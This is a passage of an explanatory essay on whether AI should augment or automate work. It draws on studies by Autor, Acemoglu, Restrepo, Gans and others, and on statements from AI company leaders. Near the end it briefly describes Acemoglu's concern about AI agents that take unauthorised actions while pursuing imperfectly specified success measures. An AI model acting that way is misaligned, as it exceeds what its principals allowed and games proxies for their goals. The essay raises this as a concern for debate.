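The study also examined which inventions lead to new work. It compared the text of American patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation, one of what it produces and one of the tasks its workers perform. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched what nail technicians produce, so it counted as augmenting their occupation. A 1976 patent for processing mail automatically matched what mail handlers do, so it counted as automating theirs. "Augmenting" is broader here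 than in the five-part framework, because it includes new products and services as well as better tools.

New job titles appeared where there were more augmenting inventions, but automating inventions did not predict them. Employment and total pay grew in occupations exposed to augmenting inventions and shrank in those exposed to automating ones. The test is demanding because the same occupations tend to be exposed to both. The researchers got similar results from inventions that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, which current hiring could not have caused. Matching texts is a crude way to tell what an invention does, but it would be surprising for it to produce such a consistent difference by chance.

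Demand also affects how quickly new work appears. Competition from Chinese imports slowed it in the occupations they hit, even when those occupations were exposed to just as many augmenting inventions. Changes in the age of the population sped it up in some personal services. So a tool that makes workers more capable may create few new tasks if customers are buying less of what those workers produce.

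The evidence since 1980 is less encouraging. From 1940 to 1980, much new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs, such as operating numerically controlled machine tools. Since then it has been mainly in well-paid professional occupations and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. Meanwhile, automation removed many of the factory and clerical jobs that people without degrees used to do, and most of the new work did not go to them. Autor and colleagues also find signs that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly since 1980, while augmentation has not strengthened to match, although they caution that their measures are too rough to be definitive.

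Later research by the same team found that new work pays more than older work for people with similar characteristics. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, this premium is four times larger when the work comes from new technology than when it comes from changes in taste, income or population. The premium is temporary because it shrinks as more people learn the skill. That fits the theory that scarcity makes expertise valuable, and it means workers need a steady supply of new tasks to keep the benefit. From 2011 to 2023, 18% of American workers were in jobs introduced since 1970. Young people and those with more education were more likely to hold these jobs, so the workers whom automation tends to displace again benefited less.

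The team also found that governments can create new work, at least by building factories. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large manufacturing plants. By 1950, the share of workers in new work was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties that got a plant than in similar counties that did not, though there had been no difference in 1940. The effect was about twice as large in manufacturing. This is encouraging for the proposal, but a government that subsidises AI for teachers or electricians has to predict how people will use it, whereas it knows roughly what jobs a new factory will create.

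### Automating the easy part of a job or the hard part

The number of tasks that computers took over cannot explain why workers in similar jobs fared so differently. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks in the United States. Both did a lot of routine paperwork that computers took over, so a simple forecast would have been much the same for both.

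| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks and bookkeepers | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Adjusted for inflation, accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% while almost a third of their jobs disappeared, and inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% while the number of their jobs nearly tripled.

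Autor and Thompson attribute this to the tasks that computers left for people. Computers took over basic bookkeeping, which was the easy part of an accounting clerk's job. The clerks who remained spent more time solving problems and making decisions, which fewer people could do. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder part, such as calculating prices and checking stock against specifications. The remaining work was mostly counting, weighing and shelving, so many more people could do the job and employers could pay them less.

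The explanation assumes that experts can do easy tasks but novices cannot do expert ones. It also assumes that a job's tasks come as a bundle, so each worker has to be able to do everything the machine does not. If employers could hand the easy tasks to cheaper staff, automating those tasks would matter much less to the experts. But employers often can't do this. Most professionals, for example, file their own travel expenses because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for.

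To test the theory on 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the vocabulary of official job descriptions. They treated a word as a sign of expertise if it was rare and typical of a particular field. "Elasticity" qualifies because it usually comes from economics, while "pernicious" is also rare but doesn't qualify because it could appear in any field. The measure works fairly well, in that occupations with higher scores generally paid more, even among workers with similar education. It fails for managers, whose job descriptions are full of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency".

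They then compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. File clerks, for instance, stopped punching cards and started entering data into computers. When the average expertise of an occupation's tasks rose by a tenth of a standard deviation in a decade, its pay rose by just under 2% relative to other occupations, and its employment fell by about 5%. When an occupation gained 10% more tasks with no change in their average expertise, its pay rose by about 3% and its employment by about 14%.

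This supports the proposal because it shows that new tasks tend to help workers and that the difficulty of those tasks matters separately. But the effects on pay are modest. Changes in expertise explained only about 4% of the differences in pay growth that the other variables did not. Some of the change in pay may also reflect different people entering a job, rather than the same people earning more or less.

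Autor and Thompson's strongest test uses routine tasks, which made up about two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared but only a sixth of those that appeared. Pay fell in occupations where the routine tasks had been the expert ones and rose where they had been the easy ones. The matching result for employment was statistically significant only after the researchers dropped four occupations in which employment had collapsed, including telephone operators. They justify this by noting that their model assumes every job has some tasks that machines cannot do. But the builders of AGI intend to make machines that can take over nearly a whole job, so the theory is least reliable in the case that most worries their critics. Autor and Thompson call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive".

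The findings also complicate the five-part framework, which treats automation as bad for expertise. Automation destroys the value of the expertise it replaces, but it can raise the value of what remains. Software that takes over patent examiners' searching could therefore raise their pay, while a tool that did the judging and left them to enter the results would lower it. Autor and Thompson (2025) point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the same technology can have both effects in different occupations, closing off elite jobs to many people while making others easier to enter.

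Which outcome is better for workers depends on which workers are counted. Multiplying the number of jobs by hourly pay gives a rough total for each occupation. By this measure, accounting clerks as a group earned about 5% less in 2018 than in 1980, even though hourly pay rose a lot for those who stayed. Inventory clerks as a group earned well over twice as much, even though their hourly pay fell, though rising demand for warehousing probably explains part of that growth. Still, there would be good reason for a bookkeeper with a secure job to want the easy tasks automated, and for someone looking for a first job in a stockroom to want the hard ones automated.

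## The case for pursuing AGI and automating most work

The proposal for pro-worker AI assumes that most people should keep earning a living from their skills. Some defenders of AGI, such as the founders of Mechanize, reject that goal and want machines to do all work. Others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, share it but think general AI will do so much good that society should build it anyway and deal with the consequences for jobs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) calls lasting job losses "undesirable and dangerous" but suspects that they may be intrinsic to a technology that replicates human thinking so broadly.

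### Faster science and cheaper goods

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the fullest account of the benefits. He dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. He guesses that it could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. By then medicine might have eliminated most cancers, prevented Alzheimer's disease and cured most mental illness, and people might live to 150.

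Amodei's estimate rests on his view that about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as genome sequencing, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that talent is scarcer than luck or money. Some discoveries also come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Amodei thinks millions of AI researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often, but doubts they could reach a hundred times, because cells take days to grow and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

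In 2024, Amodei's best examples of AI making discoveries were narrow tools such as AlphaFold. General models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics and written the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In his 2026 essay, Amodei also points to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as proof that AI now matters strategically, because people could use systems like it to disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. Although this is a danger, it is also evidence of what general systems can do.

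Medicine may take longer. Amodei admits in the same essay that nobody knows exactly how AI will speed it up, and notes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulation in America or Europe. He wants regulators to set standards now for accepting AI simulations in place of some animal tests, and to find faster ways to approve very effective treatments. Mathematical proofs don't require cell cultures or clinical trials, so the successes in mathematics are better evidence of how well the models reason than of how soon they will produce cures.

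Cheaper goods are another part of the case. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Altman wants intelligence to become "too cheap to meter" and hopes to "flood the world" with it. Suppose a plumber's labour accounts for $70 of a $100 repair, and a machine can do the same work for $10. The repair now costs $40, and every customer is better off, including workers in other trades. If machines replace labour in every trade, everything gets cheaper, but most customers no longer have a wage to spend.

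Defenders of AGI also look forward to the end of drudgery. Altman and Pachocki compare AI with the electricity that reached rural America in the 1920s, when people still hauled water and washed clothes by hand, which few would want to do again. But much of that work was unpaid, so a family that bought an electric pump gained time without losing income, while a hotel cleaner replaced by a robot gains time but loses her pay.

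Critics mainly object that the gains may go to a few. Amodei accepts this risk and warns that the economy could get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". In September 2026 his company, Anthropic, modelled three paths for the American economy. Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* reports that AI raised output by 2030 in all three, but that owners of capital could take a larger share of it.

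The medical argument also supports automating research more than automating most work. A society could want AI to look for cancer drugs and still prefer people to teach its children. Defenders can answer that general ability is hard to confine to research, because a system that can plan experiments, order materials and direct laboratory staff for weeks could probably manage an office too.

### The claim that full automation is inevitable

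Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), argue in *The future of AI is already written* that society cannot choose between AGI and tools for workers. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley and say that barriers can only delay its arrival.

Barnett and his co-authors start their historical argument with inventions that several people made at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and his co-authors estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later. They conclude that inventions follow quickly once the prerequisites exist, no matter who makes them.

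They find the same pattern in whole societies. They think most problems have only one efficient solution, and that societies facing the same problem will find it. For example, when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, money, the number zero, professional armies and officials who collected taxes.

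One objection is that governments have held back some technologies, such as nuclear power. Proponents reply that this was easy because coal and gas could do the same job. Nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and countries kept building them despite treaties. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Proponents accept that human cloning is an exception, but say that cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage.

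Some proponents of automating most work liken AI to nuclear weapons because it could raise productivity in almost every industry. For example, someone has to be in the room to use even the best vacuum cleaner, but a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. These proponents therefore expect companies that automate to beat those that only assist their staff, and countries that refuse to automate to fall behind.

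The history is better evidence that inventions will appear than of how people will use them. Ancient Mexicans put wheels on small clay figures but never built carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. That is the kind of physical constraint Mechanize's founders emphasise, but the example also shows that knowing about an invention does not determine its role in the economy. American and Japanese carmakers introduced similar robots but organised the work around them differently. Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, also rejects total determinism, arguing in *Technocalvinism* that people can speed up some technologies relative to others.

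Delaying automation also matters more to workers than the stream metaphor suggests. A 50-year-old bookkeeper who keeps her job for another fifteen years can retire from it, so it matters little to her whether a machine eventually takes over the work.

Competition may be a reason to adopt common rules rather than to give up on restraint. Anthropic (2026) makes nearly the same point about markets in a policy framework, warning that a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market". But it concludes that if unemployment reached about 10%, governments should consider rules that manage the pace of job losses and apply to every firm. Such rules would remove the competitive disadvantage of slowing down within a country, but would do little about competition between countries, where Mechanize's argument is harder to answer.

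Mechanize has a commercial interest in full automation. According to its launch announcement, quoted in *You Better Mechanize*, it develops simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI. This interest may help explain the founders' enthusiasm, but it doesn't make their argument wrong. They believe that others would automate the economy without them, so they can only affect when it happens. They want it to happen sooner because they expect it to bring medical cures and an unprecedented age of invention.

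### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

Even if companies build AGI and compete freely, they might not automate everything. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers could do any job but computing power is still scarce. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an Anthropic advisory council.

He assumes that, for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute can replicate what a person does. This includes physical work, where he counts energy along with compute, and work that seems to need a human touch. He also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit.

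He then divides work by how much growth depends on it. Work is a *bottleneck* if output cannot keep growing unless people or machines do more and more of it, or its value rises without limit. Producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science are likely examples. Work is *supplementary* if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed. He suggests hospitality, crafts and design as examples, and adds that academic economics may qualify.

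Computers eventually take on all bottleneck work. If they did everything except deliveries, for example, factories would make more and more goods while the number of drivers stayed the same. At some point it would be worth using compute for deliveries. Drivers could keep working alongside the machines, but growth would no longer depend on them. Some supplementary work might stay entirely human because compute would be more useful elsewhere.

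This changes what determines pay. A driver is now worth the compute that she saves. Suppose it takes 10 units of compute to replicate her week's work, and each unit could produce $60 of output elsewhere. Her employer will not pay more than $600, because at that price a computer could do the job. Competition between employers keeps her pay from falling below $600, because replacing her would use up compute worth that much. In general:

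wage = output per unit of compute × compute needed to replicate the worker's skill

If a worker can do several tasks, the formula uses the one that takes the most compute to replicate. People whose supplementary work is not automated earn less than the formula gives, because companies would automate their work too if they earned more.

The labour share follows from the same reasoning. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, one can add people and computers together by measuring people's skills in units of compute:

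labour share = human compute ÷ (human compute + machine compute)

With 100 drivers, human compute is 1,000 units. It stays at 1,000 however many data centres companies build.

| Machine compute (units) | Weekly output | Weekly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $120,000 | $600 | 50% |
| 9,000 | $600,000 | $600 | 10% |
| 99,000 | $6,000,000 | $600 | 1% |

Output grows fifty-fold from the top row to the bottom, and all the increase goes to the owners of compute. Labour's share of output tends to zero, although nobody's wage has fallen.

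Restrepo also proves that workers' total pay cannot be lower than it was before AGI. He imagines moving a small group of workers to a zone without AGI, where they produce as people did before and earn their old wages. The AGI economy loses whatever they were producing in it. In a competitive market, this loss must be at least as large as their old wages, or someone could already have profited from setting up the zone. Workers in the AGI economy must therefore earn at least as much in total as they did before.

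The proof holds only if skill and compute are the only scarce resources. If demand from data centres raises the price of land and electricity, people in the zone would pay more for them too. Similarly, in the task model, automation can lower wages while the stock of machines is fixed. Restrepo replies that AGI would help to produce more energy and make more land usable, and that total income from wages and land would still rise. But tenants who own no land could pay higher rent without receiving any of the income from land.

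Some groups of workers can also lose pay while total pay rises. If compute is the main constraint, the change is gradual and total pay grows throughout. If compute is plentiful and companies are waiting for better software, a breakthrough can let machines take over a task suddenly. Workers can move to their remaining tasks, but once machines can do the last one, their pay drops to the cost of the compute that replaces them.

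Nobody knows how long this would take. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers could together perform about 10²¹ in 2023. On those figures, computers matched at most 100,000 brains and would need to become about 80,000 times more powerful to match eight billion. Yet Altman predicted in March 2026 that data centres could hold more cognitive capacity than everyone outside them by late 2028. Comparisons with the brain may be the wrong guide to the computing power needed, since a pocket calculator does long division with far less computation than a person needs.

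Other economic models give people a larger economic role because they make different assumptions. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), machines can never do one essential kind of physical work. If that work always accounts for 30% of firms' costs, labour keeps 30% of income however much compute there is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats checking machines' work as the bottleneck. Companies that deploy agents faster than people can verify the results would produce output that looks valuable but damages the economy. Both models depend on a limit to what AI can do, so better robots or reliable automatic checking would weaken them. Computers can already check many mathematical proofs but have no comparable way to check a business plan.

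### Sharing the proceeds

If machines can produce this much, taxing their owners may make more sense than protecting jobs. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) proposes giving workers a "small sliver" of the extra output. In the last row of the table, the owners of compute receive $5.94 million a week. A 10% tax would raise $594,000, or $5,940 for each worker, almost ten times the $600 wage. Anyone who trusted the government to collect and share that money would see little point in holding back machines to protect jobs.

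Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, whose returns belong to everyone. Amodei would pay for a basic income by taxing AI companies or raising the tax on capital gains. Anthropic proposes investment accounts for all Americans, partly funded with shares in AI companies. It wants to start them before any large job losses because they need time to grow, and it admits that they could not make up for permanent losses that came soon. It points out that the American tax system takes more from labour than from capital, so job losses would shrink revenue just as more people needed support. For unemployment beyond historical peaks, it lists possible taxes and payments but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

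The critics doubt that the owners would keep paying. A parliament can repeal a tax it passed the year before, and people without jobs cannot strike to defend it. Brynjolfsson calls this loss of bargaining power the Turing Trap. *Three AI Futures* also warns that criminals or a government could seize the machines and use them to oppress everyone else. If these fears are right, people should secure their share while employers still need them, rather than wait until AGI has made society rich enough to be generous.

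Revenue from national taxes would also not reach many people who lose work. A call-centre worker in Manila could lose her job to an American company's model, but she has no vote on how the United States taxes that company. Anthropic notes that only 52% of the world's population has any form of social protection.

Work provides more than income, as Restrepo acknowledges in the title of his paper. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI "we would not be missed". Amodei argued in 2024 that life could still be meaningful, since most people are not the best in the world at anything and do not seem to mind. He enjoys swimming, video games and seeing friends, which have no economic value, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships.

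But these are the pastimes of a man with a demanding job, so they are weak evidence of how people would feel if nobody needed anything they could do. By June 2026 Amodei considered purpose "ultimately more important" than income, and thought policy could mainly give society time to work it out. Anthropic suggests using some of the wealth from AI to pay for more work in care, teaching and other understaffed services. This would redistribute wealth while trying to keep people in useful work, which is much of what advocates of pro-worker AI want.

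### What the companies say about replacing people

In public, the largest companies mostly avoid arguing for a world without work. In a post on 1 May 2026, Altman promised to augment people and called "jobs doomerism" probably wrong in the long term, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*. He expected people to find more fulfilling work, and said that those who did not want to work hard would not have to. The first outcome requires that people's work still commands a good wage, and the second that they can live well without one.

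*AI's big messaging pivot*, a post on Noahpinion, traces how Sam Altman's message about jobs has changed. In 2014 he worried about "a new idle class", and in 2021 he expected the price of many kinds of labour to "fall toward zero". Since 2024 he has said that people will find new things to do. By late May 2026, according to *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (Small, 2026), he was "delighted to be wrong" about how quickly office jobs would vanish. The Noahpinion post suggests commercial reasons for the change: voters have turned against AI, politicians are considering tighter control, and a friendlier message sets OpenAI apart from Anthropic, whose chief executive has warned loudly about job losses.

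The post also describes an increasingly popular view that, after AGI, people will do jobs in which customers pay for human company. The economist Alex Imas expects lasting demand for nurses, therapists, performers and personal chefs. The post's author is less sure, having seen passengers pay extra for a driverless taxi to avoid talking to a driver. In Restrepo's model, such jobs could survive, but their pay would never exceed the cost of an AI that customers liked equally well.

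Some signs suggest that the companies are sincere. Anthropic says it trains business customers to build up their workers' abilities and encourages them to do more with their existing staff. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see* reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed "We Must Act Now", which warns of possible large-scale job losses and asks for guardrails. Their signatures are weaker evidence because the statement proposes no specific policy.

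Their technical goals are harder to reconcile with this. OpenAI has not withdrawn its charter's definition of AGI, although its 2026 principles mention the term only twice, compared with twelve times in the charter. Altman and Pachocki expect AI to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, working "in tandem" with its staff. Amodei's description of powerful AI fits a colleague rather than a tool, since the AI would take on a task lasting weeks and finish it "in the way a smart employee would".

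Part of the confusion comes from the word "augment". Economists use it to mean that workers keep their tasks, whereas the companies seem to mean that people stay in charge and get more done. An agent that completes a day's programming has automated those tasks, even if a programmer chose the project and is happy with the result. People may still decide what is worth doing, as Altman and Pachocki expect, but that role may not employ many of them. Amodei has predicted that AI will let one person create a billion-dollar company, which would greatly augment the founder in the companies' sense but employ no one else.

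## The objection that no technology is pro-worker in itself

Joshua Gans and Karthik Tadepalli think the economists' distinction between automating and augmenting work is a poor guide too. They deny that a tool can be pro-worker in itself, because its effect on pay depends on how many people have the skill it supports and how much more customers buy when the price falls. Both still want workers to share in the gains from AI. Gans somewhat prefers technologies that raise labour's share of income, and Tadepalli wants economic policy to redistribute the proceeds.

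### Scarce expertise and universal education

The MIT economists call their definition of pro-worker technology innocuous because they assume that everyone wants expertise to rise in value. Gans is not sure that everyone should want this. Autor himself has written that expertise pays well when it is scarce. But the definition also requires a tool to expand what workers can do, which will often make expertise less scarce, and the more a tool spreads an ability, the less people will pay for it.

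Gans's main example is education. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well. Then schools taught everyone, and literacy stopped being a special advantage. By the logic of scarcity, universal education was not clearly pro-worker, yet Gans can't recall anyone saying so, and he doubts the MIT economists believe it.

He adds that workers' total income could fall as a skill spreads, much as an industry's profits fall when competitors break a monopoly. Suppose a town of 100 workers has ten scribes, who together write 300 letters a week at $10 each and earn $300 apiece, while everyone else earns $100. A school then teaches everyone to write. The price of a letter falls to about $3.33, so someone who writes 30 letters a week earns $100, the same as other workers. The town now buys 450 letters a week from 15 writers, but workers' total weekly pay drops from $12,000 to $10,000.

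Whether workers are worse off depends on who buys the letters. If the buyers are other workers, they save $2,000 on the first 300 letters, exactly what the scribes lose, and get another 150 letters cheaply. If the buyers are landlords, the $2,000 goes to them. The example also leaves out most benefits of literacy, such as being able to keep accounts or learn another trade from a book.

The definition is less paradoxical than Gans suggests, because expertise must be useful as well as scarce to be valuable. A scanner that lets surgeons find tumours they used to miss makes their training more useful without letting untrained people operate. The paradox does apply to expertise-levelling tools, but Acemoglu and colleagues already describe the effects of these tools on workers as mixed. They could say the same of schools without opposing them, just as they welcome cheap glucose tests regardless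 of how the tests affect pay.

But this defence makes the label less useful. Gans guesses that a normal person would count labour-augmenting and expertise-levelling tools as good for workers, along with tools that create new tasks. If a technology can be good for most workers without being pro-worker, a government that wants to help workers can't rely on the label alone to find technologies that do so.

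Gans also doubts that anyone can categorise a tool correctly before people use it. The teaching aid that the MIT economists are helping to develop might make experienced teachers' skills more valuable, but it might also let many more people teach well. That would be good where teachers are scarce, but it would make the aid an expertise-levelling tool, with mixed effects on teachers' pay.

### How demand changes the result

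Tadepalli argues more broadly that AI's effect on labour depends on the economy, not on AI itself. Fertiliser, for example, raises farm output without automating any farm work, so it counts as augmentation. But people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so farms need fewer workers to feed them.

The size of this effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose a tool doubles what workers produce in an hour, labour is the only cost, and hourly pay stays the same. Competition then halves the price. If the elasticity is a constant, ε, purchases rise to 2^ε times their old level. Each unit takes half as long to make, so

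hours after ÷ hours before = 2^ε ÷ 2 = 2^(ε − 1).

At an elasticity of 0.5, hours fall by about 29%. At 1.5, they rise by about 41%.

This assumes that workers can join or leave the trade at the going wage. If long training keeps the number of workers fixed, and their hours don't change, pay adjusts instead. Output doubles, the price falls until customers buy all the output, and each worker's income is multiplied by 2^(1 − 1/ε).

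| Price elasticity | Purchases if the price halves | Hours, if workers can join or leave | Pay, if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 41% | Down 29% | Down 50% |
| 1 | Up 100% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | Up 183% | Up 41% | Up 26% |
| 2 | Up 300% | Up 100% | Up 41% |

The same tool can even have opposite effects on the same occupation in different places. A small country that exports most of its grain can double its grain sales without lowering the world price much, so fertiliser might raise farm employment there while lowering it in the world as a whole.

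Halving the price is a generous assumption, too. If wages are half of a firm's costs and the other costs stay the same, doubling workers' speed cuts the price by only a quarter. Hours then rise only if the elasticity of demand is above about 2.4.

This arithmetic is the same for augmentation and automation. Suppose a bookkeeper spends half her time entering receipts and half advising clients. One program could make her twice as fast at both, while another could enter the receipts by itself for almost nothing. With either program she needs half as many hours per client and can halve her price, so the effect on her total hours is the same. But the second program also changes the expertise her job requires. It leaves her with only the advice, which fewer people can give, so her hourly pay may rise, as it did for the accounting clerks whom Autor and Thompson studied.

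Tadepalli's other examples are about banking and come from an essay by David Oks. Cash machines took over some of bank tellers' work but increased demand for branches, which helped tellers' employment. Mobile banking on the iPhone later reduced the need for branches, and tellers' jobs disappeared. For example, a hypothetical bank with 100 branches and 20 tellers in each employs 2,000 tellers. Cash machines cut the number needed per branch to 14, but the bank opens 50 more branches, so it employs 2,100. Then customers switch to their phones, the bank closes half its branches, and 1,050 tellers remain.

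Tadepalli thinks the iPhone certainly meets the MIT economists' definition of a pro-worker technology, but that is debatable. The phone itself doesn't imitate a teller, but a banking app that moves money between accounts does some of what tellers did, which looks like ordinary automation. The example is more useful for showing that general-purpose technology is hard to classify. Apple's engineers were not trying to replace bank tellers, and the same phone also runs apps that help people do their jobs. Language models are at least as general as the phone, so they present the same difficulty.

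One reader of Tadepalli's post compared spreadsheets with word processors. Both made office workers faster, but demand for accounting grew greatly, while typing pools disappeared. Demand is probably only part of the explanation, because word processors also made it easy for managers to type their own letters. Typists lost out partly because their skill became less scarce, which is Gans's point.

### When automation is better for workers than augmentation

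If scarcity and demand matter this much, automating a task could sometimes help workers more than assisting the people who already perform it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue in *The Turing Transformation* that the effects on inequality depend more on whose tasks a machine automates than on whether it automates any.

Their model lets us test the claim that augmentation is better. In the earlier example of three city drivers, a navigation device made one expert's knowledge of the streets unnecessary. Suppose engineers had instead built a route-planning tool that only someone who knew the streets could use, and it raised the expert's output to $120, net of the tool's cost.

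| | Expert's daily pay | Each other worker's | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new tool | Up to $100 | $60 | Up to $220 |
| Tool that helps the expert | Up to $120 | $60 | Up to $240 |
| Device that replaces the expertise | $84 | $84 | $252 |

The expert would prefer the tool that augments, but the other two would prefer the one that automates, which also gives the three of them more in total. This ranking does not always hold. A planning tool that raised the expert's output to $140 would produce the highest total, though it would widen the gap in pay.

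Goldfarb's slides, published by Microsoft (2024), quote the journalist John Markoff, who thought the answer lay in the "very human decisions of engineers and scientists". Engineers do choose what to build, but in this example well-meaning engineers would also have to find out how many people already knew the streets, and then decide whether they cared more about the expert or the newcomers.

How much better the machine is than people also matters. In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson warn of "so-so automation", which replaces people without raising productivity much. One of their examples is self-checkout kiosks that work badly, so shops need fewer cashiers but service doesn't improve. Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, replies that reorganising a business around AI is so hard that firms will do it only when the gains are large. He mentions programmers whose productivity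 rose by as much as 50% with an AI assistant. He also sees no evidence that firms undervalue their staff when they adopt AI, and notes that demand for radiologists kept growing after AI experts advised hospitals to stop training them.

His reply is more convincing for ambitious projects than for kiosks, which a shop can install without changing much else. Still, the size of the gain also matters in the task model, at least while the stock of machines is fixed.

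A shortage of workers may also change the result. In a 2026 paper, Acemoglu, Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott found that American regions with lower birth rates later had faster wage growth. They think businesses there adopted labour-saving technology because young workers were scarce. The economics blogger Noah Smith sees a tension between this paper and Acemoglu's warnings that automation pushes wages down and his earlier finding that industrial robots did so.

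The findings need not conflict. Automation might raise wages when it does work that employers can't find people for, and lower them when it pushes people out of their jobs. If so, the same machine can be good or bad for workers depending on the labour market, much as Tadepalli argues.

Smith also doubts the evidence on birth rates. A similar result across countries loses statistical significance once the researchers control for factors such as education and urbanisation. Within the United States, talented people moved to cities like Boston and San Francisco after 1970 as knowledge industries grew there, which could by itself explain the faster wage growth.

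### Whether new tasks escape the objection

Acemoglu and his co-authors can accept much of this. Tadepalli grants that their framework allows for the ambiguity, but complains that their rhetoric does not reflect it. They base their case on the creation of new tasks, which raises the labour share in the task model.

That result requires people to perform the new tasks. Suppose people perform 50 of 100 tasks and ten new ones appear. If machines perform all ten, the labour share falls from 50% to about 45.5%. If people and machines take five each, it stays at 50%. A new home battery might create work for electricians this decade and for robots in the next, even if its design never changed. Nobody can tell from an invention alone whether it will create tasks for people, and predicting this gets harder as AI improves at unfamiliar work.

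Gans describes this category as technology so different that people have to do new things to make it work. Taken literally, that would include badly designed software that creates work for a team of consultants. Acemoglu and his co-authors presumably mean work that produces something worth having, so they would need a criterion other than the number of tasks created to exclude such software.

The patent study by Autor, Chin and colleagues is a better defence, because workers generally did better in occupations exposed to augmenting inventions than in those exposed to automating ones. Fertiliser and cash machines could then be real exceptions to a pattern that still holds on average.

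But Autor and colleagues counted new products and services as augmenting, and these tend to attract new customers. Some of what they measured may therefore be the growth in demand that Tadepalli considers decisive. Their findings apply less to tools that only help people make the same product faster, as many AI assistants do.

### The Economist's attack and the October exchange

The dispute became more personal on 17 August 2026, when The Economist published "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing". Much of the article is about Acemoglu's research on why some countries are rich, including the patchy data on colonial death rates behind a famous 2001 paper. The article also criticised *Power and Progress* for playing down how much technology has enriched the average person, according to long excerpts in the blog post *I can't help it, the road just rolls out behind me*.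 In *The Economist versus Acemoglu*, Ibrahim Ozturk reports that the magazine called pro-worker AI attractive but self-evident. Ozturk also asks who "we" are when Acemoglu says that we should steer AI.

Acemoglu called the article "a hit piece", and leading economists quickly defended him. A Project Syndicate commentary reprinted by Dhaka Courier argues that the magazine's real target was his policy agenda for AI. Its evidence is that the article goes through old academic disputes and only then explains that they matter because of his influence on AI. That may be true, but the magazine's motives don't affect whether pro-worker AI is a useful category.

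Ozturk answers the charge that the idea is obvious by asking why company incentives and tax systems then so often favour automation. This answers The Economist well but not Gans, because people can agree that AI should help workers and still not know which tools will do it. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy*, which defends Acemoglu from the left, also calls his proposals "all too vague".

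Ozturk has a stronger reply to the question about "we". Executives and investors already steer AI, he writes, so leaving it to the market means leaving the choice to them. He also disagrees with Tadepalli and others who would concentrate on redistributing the gains. Drawing on the economist Dani Rodrik, he argues that companies create inequality through everyday decisions about investment and hiring, and that waiting to repair it afterwards is inefficient and politically dangerous. This is a reason to care about how companies use AI, but not a guide to which tools they should build.

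In early October Acemoglu began posting a daily question about AI on Twitter. Gans answered all seven and later published the exchange. Acemoglu first asks whether the danger is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence", by which he means AI agents that do things nobody authorised because they pursue measures of success that nobody could fully specify. He also asks whose objectives the models serve, since the leaders of AI companies and American workers have rather different interests. Gans replies that an AI can be both superintelligent and distorted. He is optimistic that people can deal with the problems after they appear, because they have learned to live with other people's distortions.

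Gans's optimism fits his doubts about pro-worker AI. If nobody can predict which tools will help workers, there is a good case for trying many and responding to the results. That works well when mistakes are easy to reverse, as when a shop stops using a bad scheduling program. But if a trade stops training apprentices, its expertise may be gone before anyone sees the effect in wage data.

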